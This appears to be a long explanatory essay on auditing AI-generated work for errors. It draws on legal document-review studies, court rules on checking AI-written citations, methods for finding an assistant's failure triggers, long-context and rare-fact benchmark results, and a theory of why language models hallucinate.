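If hourly pay is the same, cost per relevant document is inversely proportional to the number of relevant documents found per hour. On topic 5, the barristers found about 3.7 times as many relevant documents per hour with continuous active learning. These costs leave out some set-up, such as the time lawyers spent choosing at least ten example documents for each topic. Both tools used such examples, so the omission affects the comparison less than the totals.

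The same figures suggest that richer material takes longer to check. Multiplying the cost per relevant document by the share of documents that were relevant gives the cost of reading one document. This averages about €2.20 with continuous active learning and €1.90 with the company's tool, a difference of roughly 18%. That corresponds to a T of about 1.2 in the break-even formula for a targeted audit, less than the 8/6 in the example month. The extra time could easily be greater for checking a citation or a long source than for reading a relevant email.

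The tools also ranked documents differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including random documents. Even if all the middle-ranked and random documents had been irrelevant, that would have lowered the share of relevant documents by only 30%. On topic 5 the share was 75% lower, at 12% instead of 48%. O'Halloran and colleagues suspect that the extra documents may also have made the company's program learn less well, but they couldn't test this separately. O'Halloran's co-authors include Grossman and Cormack, whose tool did better in the comparison.

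### The elusion test

After a targeted search, reviewers who stop before reading every document can use an elusion test to estimate how much relevant material they missed. They draw a random sample of the documents they discarded unread and count the relevant ones.

Suppose that reviewers discard 100,000 documents, check 1,500 of them at random and find 3 relevant ones. The rate in the sample is 0.2%, which implies that they missed about 200. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate runs from about 0.07% to 0.59%, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 590. If the review had found 1,800 relevant documents, its estimated recall would be

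1,800 / (1,800 + 200) = 90%

and the interval would run from about 75% to 96%. Lawyers often choose the sample size by its margin of error, and a sample of 1,500 has a margin of at most about 2.5 percentage points. That sounds precise, but 2.5% of 100,000 is 2,500 documents, more than the review found in total.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. It counts every document they marked relevant as a success and leaves out relevant documents they wrongly rejected. O'Halloran and colleagues add that the original reviewers often run the test themselves, knowing that the sample shouldn't contain anything relevant.

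To see how much this matters, they compared elusion tests of the company's tool with what they call a confusion test, in which an independent reviewer checked samples of both read and unread documents without knowing how anyone had marked them. The table gives the recall estimated from each test.

| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewer | Elusion test, independent reviewer | Confusion test |
|---|---|---|---|
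| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

When the original reviewers read the samples, the elusion test overstated recall on five of the six topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points. Bias towards their own work can't explain all of this, because the independent reviewer's estimates were even higher on topics 3 and 7. The estimates were also unstable. On topic 10, two people who read the same sample produced recall estimates of 89% and 15%.

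O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to abandon the elusion test, but their alternative still includes a random sample of 1,600 documents that neither tool had selected. They add a blind second reading of documents that people have already reviewed. Their design takes more work because it calls for 5,600 sampled documents, compared with about 2,400 in a typical elusion test. After a targeted audit of AI answers, a team could likewise give a second reviewer a mixture of audited and unaudited answers without saying which are which.

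### Errors in AI-written legal work

Lawyers now also have to check text that AI has helped write, looking for errors rather than relevant documents. A widely cited 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford measured how often AI legal research tools hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the study found rates of 17% to 33% for tools that retrieve documents before answering.

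Those products date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. The figures also depend on the questions asked, and would be higher if the questions probed suspected weaknesses.

Newer evidence points to errors that are harder to notice. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, summarises a test of AI-written briefs by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cases they cited were real, so a reviewer who only looked for invented cases would have missed these errors. Hicks gives no error rates to compare with the 17% to 33%.

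The best record of errors that reached the courts is a database researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It tracks decisions in cases where AI produced invented citations or other false material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

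The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may reflect delays in finding cases. The database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It has since grown by about 1,620, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. The other 230 or so are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found later, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

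The database also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A case can enter the database only after someone has noticed the error and a court has written about it. A real case cited for the wrong point is more likely to go unnoticed than an invented case, which is easy to prove fake once someone looks it up. The fall in recorded cases therefore doesn't establish that legal errors overall are falling, although Charlotin doubts that hallucinations are a major problem.

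### Why courts want every citation checked

In November 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit adopted a rule for filings prepared with AI, which requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027 the court can respond to violations by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose financial penalties.

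Other courts set their own limits on what a person has to check. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* covers any language that AI drafted, even if a person edited it later. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* applies to any portion of a filing that AI produced or modified. Connecticut state judges require independent verification of all AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

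The duty to check is older than these rules. Earlier in 2026 the Tenth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $1,000 towards her opponent's costs after she cited a case that ChatGPT had made up. The judges called her conduct reckless because lawyers have a fundamental duty to confirm that all the cases they cite exist and support the point, according to Colorado Politics (2026). When the court proposed the new rule in September, its clerk explained to Reuters that lawyers already had to verify their filings, but the court kept seeing cases where they hadn't, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

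Sampling cannot satisfy a duty that applies to each citation. If one of a brief's 40 citations is invented, a lawyer who checks 10 at random has a 25% chance of finding it, and would have to check 38 to have a 95% chance. A low average error rate also offers little protection. If AI invents one citation in 200, about 18% of briefs with 40 citations will contain at least one invented citation. Opposing lawyers and the judge then have to deal with the invented citations, and judges have complained that invented cases distract them from the merits.

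Document review works under a different standard because of its volume. One person can check forty citations in a court filing, but O’Halloran and colleagues estimate that one person reading 300 documents a day would need nine years to get through a million. US procedural rules therefore require a reasonable search whose burden does not outweigh its likely benefit, and lawyers can accept that they will miss some relevant documents.

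Checking every citation completely covers one trigger group, but it won't catch a brief that leaves out its best argument or a case it should have cited. A law firm could reasonably check every citation and sample the rest of its AI-assisted work.

None of this evidence gives the number of errors found per hour of checking legal filings. Charlotin's database records the court, the AI tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not how long it took to find the error. The Irish study measured time, but its barristers were looking for relevant documents rather than errors. The researchers took the times from the review platform's logs and ignored gaps of more than five minutes between decisions. A firm could easily log its citation checks the same way and calculate how many errors it finds per hour.

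## Finding the failure mechanisms and testing that they are real

Lawyers searching for relevant documents start from a written request that describes them. People who review an assistant's answers have no such description of its errors, so they first have to find out how it goes wrong. They can do this in six steps:

1. Read a random batch of outputs, along with the inputs and any documents the system retrieved.
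2. Note the first thing that went wrong in each.
3. Group the notes into kinds of error.
4. Count each kind.
5. Propose a trigger for each common or serious kind.
6. Test whether the trigger is real.

The first four steps follow the "error analysis" in Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, a guide to testing AI products. Their advice comes from their own projects and from teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, not from experiments. They call it "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

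### Reading, grouping and counting

The reader needs the whole record of each case, which engineers call a trace. If an assistant gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, the reader can't tell without the retrieved documents whether it misread the current policy or correctly quoted an old one. Noting only the first failure in each trace avoids counting one problem several times, because early mistakes often cause later ones. If the assistant looks up the wrong order, for example, the price, delivery date and refund it gives may all be wrong too.

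Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed marking scheme beforehand, because readers checking off its items can overlook problems it omits. They also tell readers to leave causes for later. For example, a reader would write "gave last year's deadline" rather than "bad retrieval", because the second is a guess about the mechanism and could influence how the notes are grouped before anyone has tested it.

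One person who knows the subject and the users should read at least 30 traces before asking a language model for help, because its early suggestions can bias the reader. After that, a model can search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reader then sorts the notes into kinds, perhaps with a model's help, and counts them. For an imaginary customer-service assistant, the result might look like this:

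| Note | Kind of error | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "Left out the exception for sale items" | Missing condition | Long input |
| "Answered the delivery question, ignored the one about returns" | Partial answer | Message with two or more questions |
| "Gave last year's deadline" | Outdated information | Retrieved document older than the current policy |

Husain and Shankar recommend reading roughly 100 traces, and continuing until new ones neither reveal a new kind of failure nor change the existing kinds. That is a reasonable place to stop, but it may still miss rare kinds of failure. A random sample of 100 traces has about a 10% chance of including a kind of failure that affects 1 trace in 1,000.

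A hundred traces may also contain too few errors to group. In the example month, where 3% of answers are wrong, 100 random answers would include about three errors. Husain and Shankar's figure makes more sense for a product that fails often, and they count as a failure anything that makes the product less useful, such as a missing tracking link. A team with few errors can add cases from complaints and earlier reviews, or write difficult questions to provoke failures. It should keep those cases separate and leave them out of the counts.

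### Why the first batch has to be random

A targeted audit deliberately leaves out most outputs, but a team can't choose its target well from a batch that was itself selected, such as a file of complaints. Suppose that 14 of 20 wrong answers in the file involved long inputs. If 70% of all answers involve long inputs, then long inputs are no more common among these wrong answers than among answers overall. Users with long documents may also be more likely to complain. A random batch includes correct and wrong answers, with and without the suspected trigger, so the team can compare them.

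Other ways of choosing traces also have weaknesses. According to Husain and Shankar, a classifier is biased towards problems it can already detect, and unusually slow or long traces may be fine.

Husain and Shankar suggest starting with a "diverse" pool, which a program builds by grouping similar traces and picking some from each group. This probably reveals more kinds of error in the same reading time than random selection. But a small group of unusual traces may supply as many cases as a large group of ordinary ones, so the counts no longer show how common each kind of error is. A team could read a diverse pool to find kinds of error and a random batch to estimate how common each one is.

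The hours spent on the random batch aren't all set-up, because the batch also serves as a random spot check.

### Comparing error rates with and without the trigger

Suppose a team suspects that long inputs cause errors. It checks 200 random answers, 60 of which had long inputs:

| | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long input | 60 | 8 | 13.3% |
| Other | 140 | 4 | 2.9% |
| All | 200 | 12 | 6.0% |

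The lift is 13.3% divided by 6.0%, or about 2.2. With only 12 errors, though, chance could account for much of the difference between the groups. The usual 95% interval for the difference between two rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers. Here the difference is 10.5 percentage points and the interval runs from about 1.4 to 19.5 points. A version based on the Wilson interval gives about 2.8 to 21.4. Both exclude zero, so long inputs probably do go with more errors.

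It is less certain that targeting long inputs will save time. The same data are compatible with an error rate for long inputs of about 1.5 to 15 times the rate for other answers. If long inputs make up 30% of all answers, that is a lift of about 1.3 to 2.9. With the checking times in the example month, a lift of 1.3 falls just short of breaking even, before counting any set-up.

Once a program can sort answers by input length, the team can compare error rates on long and other inputs more precisely with the same number of checks. If the team randomly draws 100 answers to long inputs and 100 others, the margin of error shrinks from about 9 points to 7.4, assuming the same error rates. To calculate the base rate, the team then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's actual share of all answers.

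The 200 answers should be a fresh batch, not the one in which the team first noticed the pattern. Reviewers who search a dozen errors for a common feature will nearly always find one, and it will appear again if they check the same dozen errors. Testing many features causes a similar problem. If a team tests 20 features unrelated to errors, on average one of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance. A second test of the few features that passed should eliminate most of the false ones.

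### Changing only the trigger

A difference in error rates between long and short inputs doesn't prove that length causes the errors. Perhaps one department sends long contracts and also asks the hardest questions. The team can compare long and short inputs within each department, but it may miss other differences that matter.

A better test is to put the same question to the assistant twice and change only the suspected trigger. For length, the team could take 100 questions with short inputs, then add irrelevant material to each input without changing the right answer. The results might be:

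| | Long version right | Long version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short version right | 82 | 13 |
| Short version wrong | 2 | 3 |

The assistant got 13 questions wrong only in the long version and 2 wrong only in the short one. The other 85 questions had the same result both times, so they don't show whether length makes errors more or less likely. If length made no difference, the 15 questions with different results would tend to split evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would happen less than 1% of the time. The added text raised the error rate from 5% to 16%, and question difficulty can't explain the rise because the questions were the same.

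To test whether long inputs cause the errors, the team can shorten the inputs that failed, but it also has to rerun the original long inputs and compare the two sets of new answers. A language model can give a different answer each time, so some errors will disappear even when the input is unchanged. Running each version several times also helps to separate an effect of length from this random variation.

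Reviewers can run this test only on features they can change. They can lengthen an input or replace an old document, but they can't learn why the assistant writes bad citations by adding one to an answer, because citations are part of the output. A trigger can also be useful without being a cause. If the department's hard questions cause the errors, reviewers can still find those errors by checking long inputs for as long as that department keeps sending long contracts, but shortening the contracts won't fix the assistant.

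### Triggers that don't help

A trigger with a lift near 1 doesn't help find errors, however plausible the mechanism behind it. Lift can be low because the trigger group is too large. A group with 80% of all outputs can't have a lift above 1.25, even if it contains every error. If an assistant searches before nearly every reply, "answers that used a retrieved document" might be such a group. The team would have to narrow it, for instance to answers that used a document older than the current policy.

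Other triggers are visible only after someone has found the error, even though they look excellent. "Answers that leave out an important exception" have an error rate of 100%, but nobody can list them without checking the answers first. The problem is harder to notice when reviewers label a question "confusing" after seeing the assistant get it wrong. To avoid this, a program can record the feature, or a person can record it before seeing whether the answer is right.

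### ProbeLLM's automatic search

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this work for questions with checkable answers. The system writes new questions, records which ones a model gets wrong and groups the failures. It is separate from the similarly named ProEval.

It starts from benchmark questions that the tested model has failed and searches in two ways. A "macro" search uses a language model to write questions on topics unlike those already tried. A "micro" search makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the tested model also fails similar questions. The question-writing model can use web search and run Python code to work out the correct answers.

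To decide where to search next, ProbeLLM gives each branch of the search a score:

failure rate so far + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of tests in the branch, N is the number in the larger branch it belongs to, and β sets how strongly the search favours branches with few tests. With β = 1 and N = 12, a branch with 6 failures in 10 tests scores about 1.1, and one with 1 failure in 2 tests scores about 1.6. ProbeLLM would try the second branch next because it has been tested only twice.

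To group the failures, a language model describes how each answer differs from the correct one. A program converts the question and this description into numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for dense clusters. A language model then describes what the failures in each larger cluster have in common. Its prompt includes typical failures and failures from the edge of the cluster, with each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help to show where the problem stops, much as the changed questions do in a test of one trigger, though the two questions in a pair may differ in more than one way.

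Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 500 questions each, 100 for each of five starting benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates ran from 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for an earlier method called AutoDetect. ProbeLLM also found more groups of failures than the existing benchmarks did:

| Model | Groups from existing benchmarks | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
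|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

For Llama, both sets of groups contain about 240 failures in total, so ProbeLLM's advantage there is greater variety. With GPT-5.2 writing the questions, the search cost less than $0.10 per test on average in every setting, but Huang and colleagues don't compare this with the hours a person would need. The failure rates apply to questions written to be difficult.

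Some of the groups may not correspond to any real mechanism. For the five models where Huang and colleagues report the figure, between 32% and 51% of ProbeLLM's cases fitted no group. They also repeated the clustering with many different settings. Two failures that shared a group under at least one setting shared one under only 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. They consider this stable, but at the lower end a team could get noticeably different groups by changing a clustering setting that has nothing to do with the model.

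People found the groups coherent. Five annotators saw sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But they could have recognised it by its subject, even if the other four didn't share a mechanism. Huang and colleagues define a failure mode by how a model fails, not by what the question is about, yet one of the groups they highlight for GPT-5.2 is a topic, "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy". The topic may be a useful trigger, but we can't tell from it whether the model lacks a fact, picks the wrong formula or makes arithmetic mistakes.

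Mistakes in the answer key can also create false failures. The annotators judged about 94% of the reference answers they examined to be correct. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its questions on average. If 6% of the reference answers there were also wrong, those errors could account for up to about a fifth of its failures.

A team can treat each description from ProbeLLM as a proposed trigger and test it like any other. The team can write new questions that fit the description, change each one just enough that it no longer fits, and compare the error rates. If the rates reliably differ, the team still needs to find out how many real outputs contain the trigger.

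### Tracing one error to others like it

Software engineers have tested whether understanding the cause of one mistake helps people find more. In Walia's *Empirical Validation Of Requirement Error Abstraction And Classification* (2006), 16 students traced faults in a requirements document to the human errors behind them, then read the document again. *Using error abstraction and classification to improve requirement quality* (Walia and Carver, 2013) describes a theatre booking system whose requirements left out a way to view reservations, and attributes the omission to the writers' lack of knowledge about the application. A reader who suspects the same gap in knowledge can look for other functions that the writers missed.

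The students worked in two teams of eight. One wrote requirements for the theatre's ticket system, the other for a system to manage rental properties, and both had real clients. Each student first used a simple checklist to look for faults in the team's document. After training, the students worked out which human errors had caused the faults and sorted those errors into 14 classes, such as poor communication or a weak method of gathering requirements. They then read the document again with those errors in mind.

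The second reading raised the total number of faults found by 75% in the theatre team and by about 155% in the other team. All 16 students found additional faults. They found faults much faster during the second reading than during the first. When Walia included the time spent tracing and classifying the errors, the rate was slightly lower than with the checklist, but the difference was not statistically significant. That rate excludes 160 minutes of training, which a team calculating yield would have to count.

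Nobody read the document a second time without the new method, so some of the extra faults may have come from rereading alone. But the students had already found the easier faults, so it would have been hard to keep finding faults at the same rate as in the first reading. The experiment supports using the method to find more of the faults in an important document, but gives no reason to expect more faults per hour.

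Walia and Carver later concluded from four studies, including this one, that the method is effective for finding faults. *Effectiveness of Human Error Taxonomy during Requirements Inspection* (Anu, Walia and colleagues, 2016) compared the original classes with a new set based more closely on research in psychology. Inspectors who used the new set found more faults and found them faster. That comparison did have a control group, but both groups used error classes, so it can't show how either set compares with a plain second reading.

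A reviewer can also settle on the wrong cause. Suppose a reviewer decides that an assistant gave an old deadline because the retrieved document was out of date, when the assistant had actually ignored the date in the customer's question. The reviewer will then search the answers based on old documents and pass over the ones where the assistant ignored a date. *Error Abstraction Accuracy and Fixation during Error-Based Requirements Inspections* (Anu, Walia and colleagues, 2016) examines how an inspector's accuracy in naming the human error affects the number of faults found.

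Walia's experiment offers some evidence that accuracy matters. Before the second reading, the students practised classifying 12 example errors, and those who got more right later found significantly more faults. They may simply have been better inspectors, since the experiment didn't assign accuracy at random. The number of faults students found was also related to their ratings of the training in tracing faults to errors, but not to their ratings of the training in the error classes. In *Issues and Opportunities for Human Error-Based Requirements Inspections*, Anu, Walia and colleagues (2017) later looked for the tasks that inspectors find hardest and concluded that better training and materials could help.

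Reviewers of AI output can guard against fixating on one cause by writing down a second before they start searching. Suppose an assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline, and it may have used an outdated policy document or ignored a date. Reviewers can replace the document with the current policy and ask the customer's question again. If the assistant still gives the wrong deadline in repeated runs, the old document can't be the whole explanation.

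## Checks for long inputs and rare subjects

Long inputs and rare subjects are sensible triggers to test for almost any assistant, because researchers have already studied why models fail on both. Their results also show that a trigger can quickly stop causing failures, since recent models do well on some tests that models only months older failed.

### Why long inputs cause errors

Suppose a customer uploads a 300-page contract and asks how much notice she must give to cancel it. The assistant may overlook the notice clause because it is in the middle of the document. It may quote a similar clause about another service, or find the right clause but miss a later amendment. It may also find everything it needs and still reason badly because the input is so long.

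In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models made better use of information near the start or end of a long input. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options. With inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle.

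Similar passages used to cause many more errors than they do now. In one test, MRCR v2, the model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests and must reproduce the reply to one of them. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations with eight such requests and between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports later scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

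Models have more trouble finding something in a long input when the decoys closely resemble it. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to find a run of words in alphabetical order within a list of about 128,000 tokens. They added eight decoy runs of the same length, each with one pair of words swapped. Accuracy fell sharply as they made the tasks harder in this and other ways. In a related task, most models did much worse when asked for all the matching sequences instead of any one, even though there was only one to find. A customer who asks for every clause on cancellation may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks for a particular clause.

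Combining evidence from several places remains difficult. In the GraphWalks benchmark, a model has to follow links between points in a long list. Agentpedia, summarising Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 with 1 million tokens when it only had to find the points linked directly to a given one, but 79.4 when it had to trace links outwards step by step.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested whether models can track something that changes throughout the input, such as the position of a ball as someone swaps the cups covering it. On inputs of 512,000 tokens, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 handled simple recall almost perfectly, but on three of the tracking tasks they were often no better than simple strategies such as guessing. The researchers told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code, so an assistant that can run programs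 may do better. A contract with ten successive amendments poses a similar problem because the current notice period depends on applying all of them in order.

Length can cause errors even when the model has found the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Larger models gave mixed results when the filler was blank space. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, while Gemini gained 6.2.

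Those models are all old now, but *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found a related effect in newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the researchers added other material to the prompt, models produced up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems. Scores on a set of olympiad maths problems fell by 9% to 15%, depending on the model.

### How much accuracy models lose

| Test | Model | Score with shorter input | Score with longer input |
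|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight similar requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR v2, eight similar requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks, tracing links | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, tracing links | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
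| LongBench, questions about documents | Jev | 93.5% (4,000–8,000) | 74.5% (about 20,000) |

The LongBench questions differ from one length to another, so the longer inputs may simply have come with harder questions.

Answering ordinary questions about documents is closer to what most assistants do. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. For most models, longer inputs also led to more invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. The rate of invented answers rose from about 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models are well behind the current leaders.

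The decline can be sudden. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Most declined fairly steadily up to 128,000 tokens, but some then dropped sharply. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12.0 points over the same range. A team that grouped all inputs above 100,000 tokens together could miss such a drop.

### Checking answers to long inputs

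A team can check these answers in three steps:

1. Sort the answers by input length.
2. Find where in the input the support for each answer lies.
3. Ask the question again with only the relevant passages, and send the answer to a reviewer if it changes.

The length should include everything the model received, including earlier conversation and retrieved documents. The team should count tokens the same way throughout, because models divide text into tokens differently. Yen and colleagues note that an input they count as 512,000 tokens is often more than 600,000 by a commercial model's count. Bands with limits at 8,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens would be a reasonable start, and checking a random sample from each will show where the error rate rises.

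To find the support, a program can search for the answer's key terms, or a language model can list the passages that bear on the question. The team should record how many passages the answer depends on, whether the input contains similar ones, and the position of each:

position = tokens before the passage / tokens in the whole input

If errors cluster around 0.5, the middle of the input, the team can give priority to answers that depend on passages there. An answer that nothing in the input supports should go straight to a reviewer, since the assistant may have invented it.

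For the re-run, the team gives the model the original question and only the relevant passages. Du and colleagues tested a similar method as a remedy. They asked GPT-4o to recite the relevant evidence and then answer from that alone, which raised scores on a long-input benchmark by up to 4%. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lose little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks when they regularly condense their context, so a shorter input need not make the answer worse.

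A changed answer is only a reason to investigate, because the short version may be wrong if it leaves out an exception. The team should also rerun the original long version, at least for the answers that changed, as in the test of a single trigger.

Suppose that the 1,500 answers in the trigger group of the example month all had long inputs. As before, 180 are wrong and each takes a reviewer 8 minutes. Assume that the re-run changes 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones:

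| | Answers | Changed in the re-run | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 180 | 108 | 72 |
| Correct | 1,320 | 132 | 1,188 |
| Total | 1,500 | 240 | 1,260 |

Reviewers can check the 240 changed answers in 32 hours. If set-up takes another 8 hours, they find 108 errors in 40 hours, or 2.7 per hour. They would find only about 29 errors by checking 240 random answers from the same group. The 60% and 10% are invented for illustration, and the advantage disappears if the re-run changes correct answers as often as wrong ones.

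The computing cost depends mainly on how often a model processes the whole input. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. A short re-run with a 2,000-token passage and 1,000 tokens of output costs about $0.07. Using the same model to find the passages in a 200,000-token input costs about $2.05, and so does re-running the original question on the full input. Doing all three for 1,500 answers would cost nearly $6,300. Re-running the question on the full input only for the 240 changed answers would cut this to about $3,700, and a cheaper model or a word search might find the passages for much less.

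The check misses errors that appear in both versions. If the contract says 30 days and an amendment changes that to 60, a search that finds only the original clause will produce "30 days" again. In the example, 72 of the 1,260 unchanged answers are wrong, or about 5.7%. A team has to read a random sample of the unchanged answers to estimate that rate.

Newer models have made some long-input triggers less useful, some more so than others. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores suggest that checking whether the model found the right passage among similar ones may no longer be worth much review time, even in very long inputs. A team using a model of that class could limit the trigger to long inputs where the answer depends on several passages or a series of changes. With a smaller or older model, length alone may still be a useful trigger.

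### Why models get rare facts wrong

A language model learns by predicting the next words in its training text, which reinforces facts that appear often. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while a little-known engineer's may appear only in an obituary. According to *RPDR* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that even larger models struggled to memorise facts that seldom appear in training data. Models also made more errors on obscure subjects in PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions about subjects of varying popularity.

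Researchers often took such errors as a sign that the model had never stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text that preceded it. They then asked about the same fact in different words and in both directions, for example which club hosted Oasis's first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

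Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without extra reasoning. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 in recall. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. The facts all came from Wikipedia, so models have probably stored fewer facts about people and companies too obscure to have a page.

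Rarity had a large effect when Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name the authors of 9,108 academic papers. They scored each answer by the share of names that were wrong or missing:

(wrong names + missing names) / (correct names + wrong names + missing names)

If a paper has four authors and the model gives two of them plus one invented name, the error score is (1 invented + 2 missing) / (2 correct + 1 invented + 2 missing), or 60%. Scores exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. The instructions required models to return only names, which discouraged them from declining to answer. An assistant that can say "I don't know" may give fewer wrong names.

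### The argument from facts seen once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain mathematically why rare facts lead to invented answers. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from a pattern. Their central quantity is the singleton rate:

sr = questions answered exactly once in the training data / N

where N is the number of training examples. If ten examples include Einstein's birthday six times, another person's twice, and Ms Ito's and Mr Braun's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

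Facts seen once help to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. With a singleton rate of 20%, roughly 20% of further questions would concern birthdays missing from the data. The model can spread its guesses over the possible dates, but nearly all the guesses will be wrong. It could still get Ms Ito's birthday right, since it could have memorised the one example.

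Under these assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N accounts for chance in the training data. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies for the answers it rates most likely.

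For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and no miscalibration, the two middle terms are about 0.5 percentage points each, so the minimum error rate is about 19%. With a million examples, the term that depends only on N rises to about 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%.

The result applies to a model after its initial training on text but before developers train it to behave as an assistant. A model can avoid the limit by declining to answer, but this increases δ. The theorem builds on an idea from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A team can't use the theorem to calculate its own error rate, because most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the singletons.

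Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of how developers score them. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for declining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If the model is 80% confident, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline.

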